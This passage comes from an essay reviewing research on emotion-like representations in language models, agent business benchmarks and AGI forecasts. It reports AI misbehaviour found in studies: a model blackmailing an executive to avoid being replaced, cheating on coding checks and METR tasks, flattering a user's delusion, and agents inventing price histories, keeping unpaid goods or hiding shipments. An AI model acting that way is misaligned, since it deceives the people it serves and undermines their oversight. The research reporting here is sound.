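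*Reproduction Report (Part 1)* (Hong, 2026) repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model whose weights anyone can download. The correlations were almost the same, but steering had different effects.

| Measurement | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with ratings, positive emotion | 0.71 ("blissful") | 0.70 ("content") |
| Correlation with ratings, "hostile" | −0.74 | −0.71 |
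| Average shift after adding the positive emotion | +212 | −4.6 |
| Average shift after adding "hostile" | −303 | +0.7 |

Llama had nearly the same correlations as Claude, but steering it did not have the same effects. Only 3 of the 35 emotions that Hong tested moved Llama's ratings in the expected direction. Hong thinks positive emotions made Llama avoid unsafe activities so strongly that the average fell, and that the shifts were small because Llama's preferences are weaker. Llama's ratings did cover a range 3.6 times narrower than Claude's, but that alone cannot explain a shift about 46 times smaller. A simpler explanation is that Hong steered the wrong layer. Sofroniew and colleagues found the correlations at almost every depth in Claude, but steering had a strong effect only in the middle layers. Hong steered a single layer two-thirds of the way through Llama.

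### Steering in other models

Other studies from 2026 also found emotion directions in many models and found that they affect what the models write, but the effects on decisions vary. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026), steering changed behaviour in models as small as 124 million parameters, though it also made some models switch to Chinese or emoji. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), steering towards joy left the text fluent, while steering towards anger produced mostly garbled profanity.

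*On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* (2026) describes emotion as "an unstable control knob" for models playing games that involve trust and sharing. Steered Qwen2.5 models often changed their choices as an emotional person might. Steered Gemma models also changed their choices, but with almost no overall tendency to change them as people would. An emotion direction can therefore influence a model's decisions without affecting them the way the emotion would affect a person's.

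### When an emotion makes judgement worse

Sofroniew and colleagues also steered Claude in tests of misconduct. In one, the model plays an email assistant that is about to be replaced and learns that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers used an early version of the model because the released one too readily recognised the scenario as a test. Without steering, the early version blackmailed the executive in 22% of trials. Steering it slightly towards "desperate" raised this to 72%, and steering it equally towards "calm" reduced it to zero. In another test, the model was given a coding task in which no honest solution could pass all the checks. Steering towards "desperate" made it much more likely to cheat, and steering towards "calm" made it less likely.

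Damasio thought emotion narrows people's options. Desperation may have narrowed the model's options in the same way, but towards blackmail and cheating. Strong anger led the model to tell the whole company about the affair instead of using it as leverage, which left it with no threat to make.

When the researchers suppressed the "nervous" direction, the model blackmailed more often and expressed fewer moral reservations. This result is closer to what Damasio would expect, since something like nervousness may have been acting as a warning. Adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so whether an emotion helped did not depend on how pleasant it was.

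Steering towards pleasant emotions could also do harm. When a user claimed that their paintings predicted disasters, the unsteered model politely suggested coincidence and proposed a way to test the claim. Steered towards "loving", it encouraged the belief and called it a gift. Suppressing "loving" made the reply more sceptical but blunter.

These results agree with the human evidence that emotion can help or harm a decision. A useful emotion has to suit the situation and have the right strength, but steering raises or lowers an emotion artificially, regardless of either. The experiments are therefore better evidence of what too much or too little of an emotion does than of whether the model's usual level helps it. They also show that a model's tone can be misleading, since steering towards desperation sometimes made it cheat while its written reasoning stayed calm.

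### How the directions compare with somatic markers

Like a somatic marker, an emotion direction can make an option more or less attractive to a model even when the model's writing shows no emotion. But Claude has no heart rate or hormones for a marker to change. Even Damasio's "as if" loop, which bypasses the body, needs a brain that maps one, whereas Claude learned its emotion directions from text about emotions.

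Claude's emotion directions also differ from human emotions in how they change over time. A person who gets terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, whereas Claude's directions mostly represent whatever emotion is relevant to the next few words. If Claude writes a story about a frightened character, they represent the character's fear, then may return to representing the assistant's own reaction when the story ends.

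Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a lasting emotional state by training a classifier to identify a speaker's emotion even when the speaker was discussing something else. It was right 39% to 83% of the time in different kinds of test dialogue, compared with about 7% by chance. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little to do with emotion. They concluded there was no good evidence of an emotional state held in persistent activity. The model might still recover an earlier emotion when needed, because it can use stored results from earlier in the conversation.

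Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, found evidence that such stored results can influence a choice. They had models write several short passages about two places with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2. The models then read the finished text again, and the researchers added a pleasant or unpleasant direction only during the passages about one zone. They switched it off before asking the model which zone it would continue in. The visible text was the same in every condition, so only the model's stored internal results could differ. The researchers measured the effect as follows:

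preference = log(probability of choosing the steered zone) − log(probability of choosing the other zone)

hidden effect = preference after steering − preference without steering

For example, if a model had no preference before and the hidden effect was 0.7, it would choose the steered zone about 67% of the time.

Steering models along the pleasant direction made them favour a zone, and steering along the unpleasant one made them avoid it. Stronger steering had a larger effect, and random directions had much less effect. The result was robust in five of the seven models, but not in Qwen3-32B or Gemma-3-27B.

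This is the closest parallel to a somatic marker so far, because an earlier state leaves a trace that later makes an option more or less attractive. It also qualifies the finding about persistence, since a trace can last without continuous activity. But the researchers put the trace there, whereas Damasio's markers come from a person's own gains and losses. The trace also seems to mark the zone as good or bad for anyone, because the answer shifted just as much when Berg and Kaiser asked which zone someone who had never visited either would choose.

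They also gave one model, OLMo-2-32B, tools to control its own steering, without telling it what the steering did. The model regularly removed unpleasant steering, more often when it was stronger, but did not seek out pleasant steering. This looks more like avoiding harm than pursuing pleasure, though nobody has yet repeated the experiment on the other six models.

Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, gave small language models the Iowa gambling task itself, with and without first having them imagine an emotional scene. Without the scene, the models gradually learned to prefer the good decks, so they did not need an induced emotion to learn the game. They may still have relied on internal signals of good and bad, which the experiment did not measure. Imagining a scene made no significant difference on average. Anger made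 one model settle on a deck about 11 rounds earlier, but made another settle later.

### What the directions might be

The most modest interpretation is that the model has learned how people write about emotion. Predicting the next line of a story requires knowing that a guilty character acts differently from a proud one. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) supports this interpretation. Hollowell repeated part of the Anthropic study on a version of Gemma 2 27B that was trained only to predict text, not to act as an assistant. The main difference between its emotion directions had a correlation of 0.72 with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is, compared with 0.81 in Claude. Even the fixed numbers that represent each word before the model processes a sentence gave a correlation of 0.48.

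Hollowell was more cautious about arousal, or how intense an emotion is. The correlation was 0.67, almost the same as Claude's 0.66, but it depended on using all 171 emotions and only the later layers, so he did not count it as replicated. He did not steer the model, so his results show how it represents emotions but not whether those representations affect its behavior.

A second interpretation is that the model uses this knowledge to play a character. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a plain-language account of the study, compares the model to a method actor whose idea of a character's feelings affects the performance. This fits the finding that the same directions represent the emotions of the assistant, the user and fictional people. The emotions still matter under this interpretation because the character answers questions and writes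 code. Unlike an actor on stage, a model playing a desperate assistant may take real actions, such as sending an email.

The directions may also help the model control its own work, much as a value function helps a learning system. *The Value Axis* (2026) describes a direction that indicates whether a model is on the right track. Steering along it changed how confident the model sounded and how often it went back to try something else. The researchers then trained 50 models to prefer particular words. After training, the preferred word had the highest internal value in 36.2% of trials, up from 21% before. Berg and Kaiser describe related work by Han and co-workers, who compared successful and unsuccessful attempts at an emotionally neutral task and found that the difference aligned with positive and negative emotions.

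These interpretations are compatible, because models may first learn about emotion from human writing and later learn to use part of that knowledge to choose. Berg and Kaiser's tests of OLMo-2-32B at several stages of training suggest this order. Hidden pleasantness had almost no effect on the model's choices when it had only learned to predict text, and little effect after it had learned to imitate good answers. The effect appeared mainly when developers trained it to favour better answers over worse ones. But this is only one model, and Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude's preferences before assistant training were already similar to its later ones, except about harmful tasks.

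### Whether this counts as emotion

In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) argue that Anthropic's term is too strong. In their view, an emotion must both interpret a situation and then reorganise how the mind works, as fear does when it narrows attention and speeds up decisions. They do not require a body or conscious feeling. They accept that Claude partly does the first, but say that its emotion directions only alter its output, as any other information in the conversation would.

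They also point out that human emotions have no consistent signature in the brain, so a consistent "fear" direction looks more like the concept of fear than fear itself. This part of their argument is weaker, because averaging 1,200 stories for each emotion would produce a single direction even if the model represented fear differently in each story.

Their point about reorganisation is stronger, although the evidence on backtracking complicates it. A model does a fixed amount of computing for each token, but a signal that makes it abandon an approach or keep checking its work changes how much computing it does overall. That is still far from the coordinated changes fear produces in a person. Zare (2026) takes a similar middle position in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, accepting that models have a limited but genuine emotional organisation. She thinks a stable character would also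 require bodily stakes, continuity over time and a self-model that ties experiences to lasting values.

If "emotion" means valuation, we can no longer safely assume that AI systems lack it. However, steering shows only that emotion directions can influence a model's choices, not that the model relies on them to choose. Testing that would require removing the directions and checking whether the model could still set priorities.

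None of these experiments can determine whether a model feels anything, and both Sofroniew and colleagues and Berg and Kaiser leave that question open. The answer matters a great deal for how people should treat AI systems, but capability forecasts do not depend on it. If two models had the same internal activity and only one of them felt desperate, they would write the same code and pass the same tests. Feeling could delay human-level AI only if it provided some ability that an unfelt process could not. Models without feeling would then keep failing at certain tasks, and forecasters could look for those failures without knowing whether machines are conscious.

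## Whether AI agents fail at decisions the way Damasio's patients did

Elliot did well on tests but failed at work, with money and in marriage, where nobody gave him problems with known answers. AI agents are language models that use software tools to pursue a goal over many steps. They now do enough long tasks for researchers to check whether they fail in the same way.

### What the emotional explanation predicts

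An agent with Elliot's problem should do very well on exams and badly at open-ended work. It might dither, as he did over his filing. It might misjudge what matters and spend a whole day on one document, or ignore long-term consequences, as he did when he put his savings into a bad venture. It would make these mistakes even when it had the facts it needed and could still remember them.

Other causes can produce similar behaviour. An agent that loses track of last week's orders will neglect its business, and a model trained to please users may give its stock away. An agent that rarely learns whether its decisions were good has little chance to improve them. So a failure supports the emotional explanation only if these causes do not account for it.

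That explanation would gain support if agents kept failing at open-ended work while their test scores rose, or if adding something that works like emotion fixed the failures. It would lose support if the failures came from false beliefs, lost information or badly chosen training, or if they declined as developers built larger and better-trained models without adding anything like emotion.

### Sutskever's two students

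In the interview where he described the patient without emotions, Sutskever also told Patel that models did very well on hard evaluations while their economic impact lagged far behind. He gave the example of a model that, when asked to fix a bug, apologises, fixes it and introduces a second bug. When the user points this out, it apologises again and brings back the first one. This is a little like how EVR kept going back to the bad decks in the card game.

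Sutskever suggested two possible explanations for this, neither of them a lack of emotion. One is that reinforcement learning might make models too single-minded. The other is that developers who want good scores at a model's release may unintentionally choose training tasks that resemble the evaluations. If models also generalise poorly, they will do well on the evaluations and much worse on other tasks.

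Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for only 100 hours and also does really well. Patel expected the second to have the better career. Sutskever agreed and said that models are like the first student, only more so. On this account, broader training or better generalisation should close the gap, and developers would not need to add emotion.

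### Language models on gambling tasks

The Iowa gambling task should be hard for an agent that lacks somatic markers or an equivalent. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, gave an 80-card version to five models and 120 people. They presented the decks as treasure chests and changed the payoffs, so that the models could not simply rely on published descriptions of the game. All five models did significantly better than the people. This is how often each chose the two good decks in the last ten rounds:

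| Player | Deck C | Deck D | Good decks together |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 32% | 29% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 44% | 71% |
| o4-mini | 80% | 15% | 96% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40% | 57% | 97% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9% | 88% | 97% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 58% | 39% | 97% |

The comparison somewhat favours the models, because each model was given a full list of its earlier choices and results, while people had to remember theirs. But poor memory doesn't explain why the three Iowa patients who could say which decks were bad still chose them. Most of these models found the good decks and kept choosing them.

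The small models that Ho and colleagues tested learned faster or slower depending on how the software handled their memory. The version that learned most like healthy people wrote short lessons from past results and read them before each choice. These notes evidently served some of the purpose that Damasio attributes to bodily signals.

The models in the study by Li, Zhang and colleagues had more trouble adjusting to risk. In the Cambridge gambling task, a coin is hidden in one of ten boxes, some red and some blue, and the player bets between 5% and 95% of their points on a colour. People bet little when the boxes were split six to four and much more when they were split nine to one. The models nearly always picked the more likely colour but hardly changed their bets. Both o4-mini and DeepSeek R1 bet about 90% of their points whatever the odds. Li, Zhang and colleagues point out that people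 with addiction or depression often fail to adjust their bets to risk.

Betting heavily does give the best average score in this game. At six to four, a player with 100 points who bets 95 will have 195 points if right and 5 if wrong:

0.6 × 195 + 0.4 × 5 = 119

A bet of 25 would leave an average of only 105, but the larger bet loses nearly all the points four times in ten. The game resets the score to 100 every eight rounds, so a player can recover from such a loss, but someone investing their savings gets no reset. The models' bets were reasonable for the game, but they are not evidence that the same models would be more careful with real money.

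Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, found clearer failures. Six models started with $100 at a simulated slot machine that paid three times the bet and won 30% of the time. A $10 bet therefore returned $9 on average, and the best choice was to stop at once. With bets fixed at $10, the models went bankrupt in 0% to 3.1% of games, depending on the model. When they could bet anything from $5 to $100, they went bankrupt in 5% to 72% of games.

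Most of the harm came from choosing again after a loss. With the same $70 limit, Llama 3.1 8B went bankrupt in 5% of games when it chose a bet once and had to keep it, and in 85% when it could choose a new bet every round. In a related investment game, prompts that asked models to set their own goals increased the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to 36%. The models often raised their targets as they played.

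This is the gambling result closest to the prediction, since the models ignored a long-term loss that simple arithmetic would have revealed. But it does not look much like a lack of emotion. People who chase losses are often upset about losing, and in Shiv's investment game the patients with vmPFC damage were less affected by their last result than healthy players. Lee and colleagues also found that telling the models to maximise expected value reduced the harm. Their models were fairly small or old, and the study had no human players for comparison.

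### Adding an emotional signal

A better test of the emotional explanation is to add the supposedly missing emotional component and see whether decisions improve. Glover (2026) tried this in *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* with Gemma 3 1B, a very small model. Glover recorded the model's emotion-related internal activity while it read about an experience, then added some of that activity back when it faced a similar situation. The model had to choose between a blue path, where earlier travellers had been injured, and a red path, where they had arrived safely.

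| What the model had | Chose the safe path |
|---|---|
| Neither facts nor emotional signal | 20% |
| Emotional signal only | 22% |
| Facts only | 52% |
| Facts and emotional signal | 80% |

Each figure comes from 40 answers. Glover compares the model that had only facts to Damasio's patients. The signal had no effect by itself but seemed to help the model use the facts it had.

The signal helped only when Gemma had to overcome two biases at once, a strong preference for blue and another for whichever option came first. When the blue path came first, Gemma chose the safe red path 10% of the time with facts alone and 70% with the signal added. Half the answers came from each order, so when the red path came first, it must have chosen safely about 95% of the time with facts alone and 90% with both. At the strength Glover used, the signal also made about half the responses go off topic. The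 experiment shows that an emotion-like signal can help a weak model, but much stronger models had already done well in a harder gambling game without one.

### A simulated vending machine

Gambling tasks are short and give a result after every choice. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) imitates ordinary work better by having agents run a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. It must find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices and collect the cash. Each step is easy, but a run can last months of simulated time. Each model had five runs, and one person played for five hours.

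| Player | Average final worth | Worst run | Average day sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 67, when the run ended |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $420 | 71 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 |

The best models beat the person on average, but every model had runs that went badly wrong, usually because of the same small mistake. A supplier's email gave a delivery date, and on that morning the model assumed the goods had arrived, although they might come later in the day. It tried to restock the machine, got an error and then took a series of useless actions. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided that its business had closed, then tried to report the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly concluded that a supplier had kept its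 money and threatened legal action with one second's notice. In another run, o3-mini wrote about 1,300 messages describing what it would do instead of using its tools to do it.

Like Elliot, these agents misjudged what mattered. But he was calm and generally well informed, while they had a basic fact wrong and wrote like people in a panic. Checking the stock again that afternoon would have solved the problem. Judging by their messages, they had too much emotion for the situation rather than too little, though Backlund and Petersson did not examine the models' internal activity.

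Backlund and Petersson also tested whether memory explained the failures. The agent could see only its most recent 30,000 tokens, though it had tools for keeping notes. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped selling 51 days after this memory had filled up, and across the models the two dates had almost no correlation (0.167). GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory. So the length of the text cannot fully explain the failures. Forgetting may still have contributed, because a full memory drops its oldest messages, and Sonnet wrote long daily notes that it never read again.

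One result fits the idea that an agent needs something at stake. GPT-4o mini sold no more without a daily fee than with one, and without it tended to get stuck waiting for the next day, much like Marsh's bedbound machine. But raising the fee to $5 did not help either, as every run then ended within 100 days. This is weak evidence, because each setting had only five runs and the results varied widely.

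### What happened as models improved

Vending-Bench 2 lasts a simulated year and scores agents on their final bank balance. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* says the benchmark adds dishonest suppliers and delivery problems, which had derailed the earlier agents. On the *Vending-Bench 2* leaderboard from Andon Labs, the company Backlund and Petersson founded, GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,515 from a start of $500, and Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182.

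Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable, but an agent that broke down after one late delivery could not do this well over a year. Progress has been uneven. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the newer Claude Opus 5.5 made only $9,235. Agents could also still earn much more, since Andon Labs once estimated that a good strategy could make about $63,000 in a year.

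The newer agents have a different fault. Opus 5.5 invented price histories to use in negotiations, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. This may not be due to a lack of guilt, because the benchmark rewards only money, and an agent has no reason to treat suppliers fairly unless its training gave it one. Even if some of their priorities were bad, these agents set them and kept to them for a year, which Elliot could not do.

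### Real shops and real customers

Real customers are harder to handle than simulated ones. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop lost money. Employees goaded Claudius into selling tungsten cubes at a large loss, and at one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic wrote that it "would not hire Claudius", but expected better models and a better set-up to fix most of the problems.

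A person with Elliot's injury might also sell at a loss without worrying about it. But the shopkeeper gave up its profits when customers pressed it to, as one would expect from a model trained to help whoever is talking to it. Agents running a kiosk in a newspaper's office showed the same weakness. Futurism reports that they started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, and went broke. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that Wall Street Journal reporters had systematically manipulated the agent into giving away all its stock. People with normal emotions get conned too, but few would be conned this often.

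Six months after the first report, Anthropic described a second phase, which used Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, better models and tools had made the business profitable, but the agent was still too friendly and easy to manipulate. Of the agent's faults, this is the one most closely tied to training for helpfulness.

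The improved shopkeeper may still have relied on something like emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues found their emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models that ran the shop. Those directions came from training on text and feedback, so if they helped the shopkeeper, engineers did not need to add a separate emotion system.

More recent results outside simulations are poor. The Slashdot item describes an AI-run shop in San Francisco in September 2026 that had no customers and was losing money fast. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents invent and run real online businesses. One of these, which prints funeral programmes, made two sales and lost $503. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three of the strongest models each ran five businesses with $1,000 per business, and that all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average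 loss of $89 and no sales. It spent only $65 per business on advertising and refused to accept websites' terms of service.

An agent that wins with little effort does not necessarily lack the drive that Marsh said only emotion could provide. Spending little is sensible for an agent that expects few sales, and its reluctance to accept terms of service looks like caution learned in training. Many businesses started by people would also lose money in their first three days, and the test had no human entrants for comparison. *AutoVend* (2026), another vending benchmark, points out that final results alone do little to explain why an agent succeeded or failed.

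### Longer tasks and a large software project

An agent that dithered or lost sight of its goal should do worse as tasks get longer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures this with a "time horizon", which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. METR found that the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months, from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran the first Project Vend shop, so its trouble with a month of business needs no special explanation.

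Horizons have since grown so much that METR has trouble measuring them. METR (2026) reported in January that its tests had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. It also describes METR's attempt to test GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks. The model's horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. Even the lowest is about 14 times Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon.

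Cheating is a failure of judgement, and steering Claude towards desperation made it more common. But a model can also learn to cheat because its training rewarded a passing score however the model got it. In that case the cause is poor feedback, and the remedy is better grading.

Some agents can now do in days work that would have taken a team much longer. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a widely used set of tools for running JavaScript programs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes moving it to Rust from another programming language, mostly with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Porting the roughly 535,000 lines of code took 11 days, with one engineer supervising. Willison (2026) highlights the methods, which included trial runs and having agents look for faults in one another's work.

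The agents could not have finished the port if they had spent a day on one file, as Elliot might have. However, a port has an unusually clear goal, because the old program shows what the new one should do. Sumner decided to start the project, partly because he was "tired of going to sleep worrying about crashes in Bun". This fits Damasio's view that feelings prompt people to use their reason. The agents could do the work without sharing his worry, but it is less clear that they would have chosen this project over others.

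### Verifiable and open-ended work

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. A task is verifiable if someone can reliably check the result, such as a mathematical proof or a program that must pass certain tests. Choosing which business to start is open-ended because there is no answer to check and the consequences may take years to appear. Kapoor and his co-authors still expect AI's capabilities to improve quickly.

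This gap is the best current evidence for the emotional explanation, since it resembles the gap between how Elliot did on tests and how he managed his life. But poor feedback would explain it equally well. A model can attempt thousands of mathematics problems in training and get a score for each, but nobody can score thousands of business ideas that way. The narrow training Sutskever describes would also explain the gap.

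If agents fail for lack of feedback, they should improve quickly once an open-ended job has a clear score, even when the job still involves months of competing priorities. If they fail for lack of emotion, a score should help much less, because they would still be bad at deciding what to do next. Vending-Bench is a rough test of this because it combines a long, varied job with a simple measure of success. Agents improved a great deal on it, which favours the feedback explanation.

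People, however, often choose well without a score. They can tell that a job is wrong for them or that a friendship is worth keeping long before they see how it turns out, and emotion probably helps. An agent in the same position would need something like an accurate value function. A direct test could start with a strong agent that still does badly at open-ended work. Researchers would give one copy an emotion-like signal of the kind Glover used and another copy better feedback, then see which improves more.

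## What the question changes in forecasts of AI surpassing humans

People who give dates for AGI often define it differently. Some definitions require skill with other people's emotions, and others do not mention it. A machine with Elliot's problem would probably count as AGI under at least one definition. Whether emotion could delay AGI therefore depends on the forecaster's definition.

### Three definitions

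*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It scores an AI on ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human intelligence. Each ability is worth 10% of the total, and an AI that scores 100% counts as AGI.

Few of those marks are for emotional skill. Theory of mind, which means working out what is in other people's minds, is worth 2%. In one sample question, Mary picks up a can of Pringles in a supermarket and takes it to the cashier. The chips inside are mouldy, and the AI has to say whether she is likely to know. Hendrycks and colleagues count understanding other people's feelings as part of common sense, which is worth another 2%, and recognising emotion in faces as part of describing pictures.

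GPT-5 got full marks for theory of mind and common sense but only 57% overall, partly because it got nothing for storing long-term memories. Only 4 of the 43 points it lost were in categories that touch on emotion, such as visual perception, the quality of its voice, and a speed test that includes picking out the angriest voice. Much of what those categories test has nothing to do with emotion.

The definition also leaves out autonomous agency, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, points out, so it is unclear whether a system that performs well only when prompted would qualify. Elliot performed very well when prompted. He easily passed the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which the definition includes and on which GPT-5 scored zero. A machine with his abilities might score close to 100% and still get stuck on minor decisions when left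 to work alone, such as how to sort its files.

Google DeepMind gives social ability much more weight. Its 2023 framework, Levels of AGI, rates systems on how well they perform and how many kinds of task they can do, which *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) calls depth and breadth. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) goes further and lists ten faculties that a general intelligence should have. One is social cognition, which includes reading faces and voices, reasoning about other people's emotions, cooperating and negotiating.

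Burnell and colleagues propose comparing an AI with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, separately for each faculty. They don't combine the results into a total score, so brilliant mathematics cannot make up for poor social skills. A system that lags behind people in even one faculty does not match the generality of human intelligence. But they judge only what a system can do, not how it does it, so a machine that felt nothing could still pass.

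Their list also includes abilities that other researchers have linked to emotion. One is noticing sudden changes that need a response, which is close to the interruptions that Simon identified with emotion. Another is setting goals and keeping to them, which Elliot could not do. However, Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in existing tests of social cognition, and they accept that nobody has established how much a weakness in one faculty matters in practice. Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced in *Measuring progress toward AGI* that Google had launched a public contest to build better tests.

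OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". By this definition, the emotional skill an AGI needs depends on how much paid work requires it. In *Four fundamentals of workplace automation* (2015), the consultancy McKinsey estimated that 29% of work activities in the US required at least an average person's ability to sense emotion. A system without that ability could in principle outperform people at the other 71%, which would probably count as "most". But a system with Elliot's difficulty making decisions would not be "highly autonomous", because an autonomous worker has to decide what to do next.

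The definitions give different verdicts on the same imaginary system:

| System | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outstanding at everything except dealing with people | No, though it could score over 90% | No | Probably |
| Excellent on tests but unable to organise a day's work, like Elliot | Probably | Only if the tests of goal-setting miss the problem | No |
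| Unable to form lasting memories, but good at working from notes | No, 90% at most | Possibly, if the notes are a built-in part of the system | Possibly |
| As good as people at everything, but feels nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it works autonomously |

A real dispute of this kind followed the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) connected the announcement to the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter. Brockman described AGI more vaguely, as a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

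Bauschard (2026) disagreed in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, arguing that Astra had not yet shown that it was better than people at most economically valuable work or had human-level intelligence across the full range of real life. Three days after the release, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang posted that AGI had arrived. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who helped write the definition based on human intelligence tests, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. So the same model made a forecast of AGI in 2026 correct by Brockman's account but not by Bauschard's.

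### Forecasts that expected social skills to come late

Forecasters have long expected machines to struggle with emotion. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford estimated how likely computers were to take over each of 702 American occupations. They judged 70 occupations by hand with a group of machine learning researchers, then used a statistical model to extend those judgements to the rest, based on nine features of each job. They concluded that 47% of US jobs were at high risk, perhaps within a decade or two.

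The nine features represented three things they thought would be hard for computers: handling objects in awkward places, creative work and social intelligence, which covered perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others. Recreational therapists, whose work requires a lot of social intelligence, had the lowest risk of automation, at 0.28%, compared with 99% for telemarketers.

Frey and Osborne were too pessimistic about computers' emotional intelligence. They thought it would be hard for computers to recognise emotion as it happened and even harder for them to respond intelligently. By early 2025, language models were scoring well above the average person on written tests of emotional understanding. Creative and intellectual work was also vulnerable to automation. Frey and Osborne put mathematicians' risk of automation at under 5%, but Fried reports that GPT-6 Astra has since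 helped to improve a result on the gaps between prime numbers.

Frey and Osborne's forecast about jobs has been more accurate. AI has not replaced therapists or primary school teachers, and AI shopkeepers that customers can persuade to give away stock still lack something Frey and Osborne would have called social intelligence. But this only weakly supports their reasoning, because a job can survive for reasons unrelated to what machines can do. For example, parents may want a human teacher even if a machine explains fractions better.

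In *A Future That Works* (2017), McKinsey rated machines below the average person at sensing emotions, reasoning about them and responding to them. It expected half of all work activities to be automated by about 2055, give or take 20 years. *The economic potential of generative AI* (2023) moved the midpoint of that forecast to 2045, with a range from 2030 to 2060. It also brought forward the dates at which machines might reach human level in many abilities, including social and emotional ones. For example, it moved the earliest date at which machines might match the average person at understanding language from 2027 to 2023.

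McKinsey's midpoint estimate for when half of all work activities would be automated moved from 2055 in its 2017 forecast to 2045 in its 2023 forecast. It dated automation much later than ability because it correctly expected the technology to take a long time to spread through the economy. Its mistake about ability was probably to treat language and emotional skill as separate problems. People often write about feelings, so a model that learns to predict text learns a great deal about both.

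The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, tried measuring AI's current abilities instead of forecasting future ones. *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators* (2025) rates AI from 1 to 5 on nine scales, where 5 is full human ability. As of late 2024, it put AI at level 3 for language but only level 2 for social interaction. At level 2, a system can pick up basic social signals, detect emotion from tone and context, and adapt slightly to past interactions.

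At almost the same time as that rating, Schlegel's team gave language models tests on which the models easily outscored people. The OECD scale includes abilities that those tests leave out, such as expressing emotion through movement and learning from earlier encounters. Both results can be correct if models knew a lot about emotion but were still poor at interacting with people. The rating is now about two years old, and none of the models it was based on is still among the best.

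More recent evidence suggests that forecasts of AI progress were generally too slow. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and Todd thinks only slightly. He also underestimated progress himself, although critics of his 2025 article on AGI had accused him of believing the industry's hype.

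Forecasters who expected emotional skill to come late may not have had any special insight into emotion. They also often overestimated how long other abilities would take.

### Estimating the delay

A simple calculation shows how much the argument about emotion should move a forecast. Emotion delays AGI only if AGI requires it and engineers have not already supplied it by the time everything else is ready. The expected delay is therefore:

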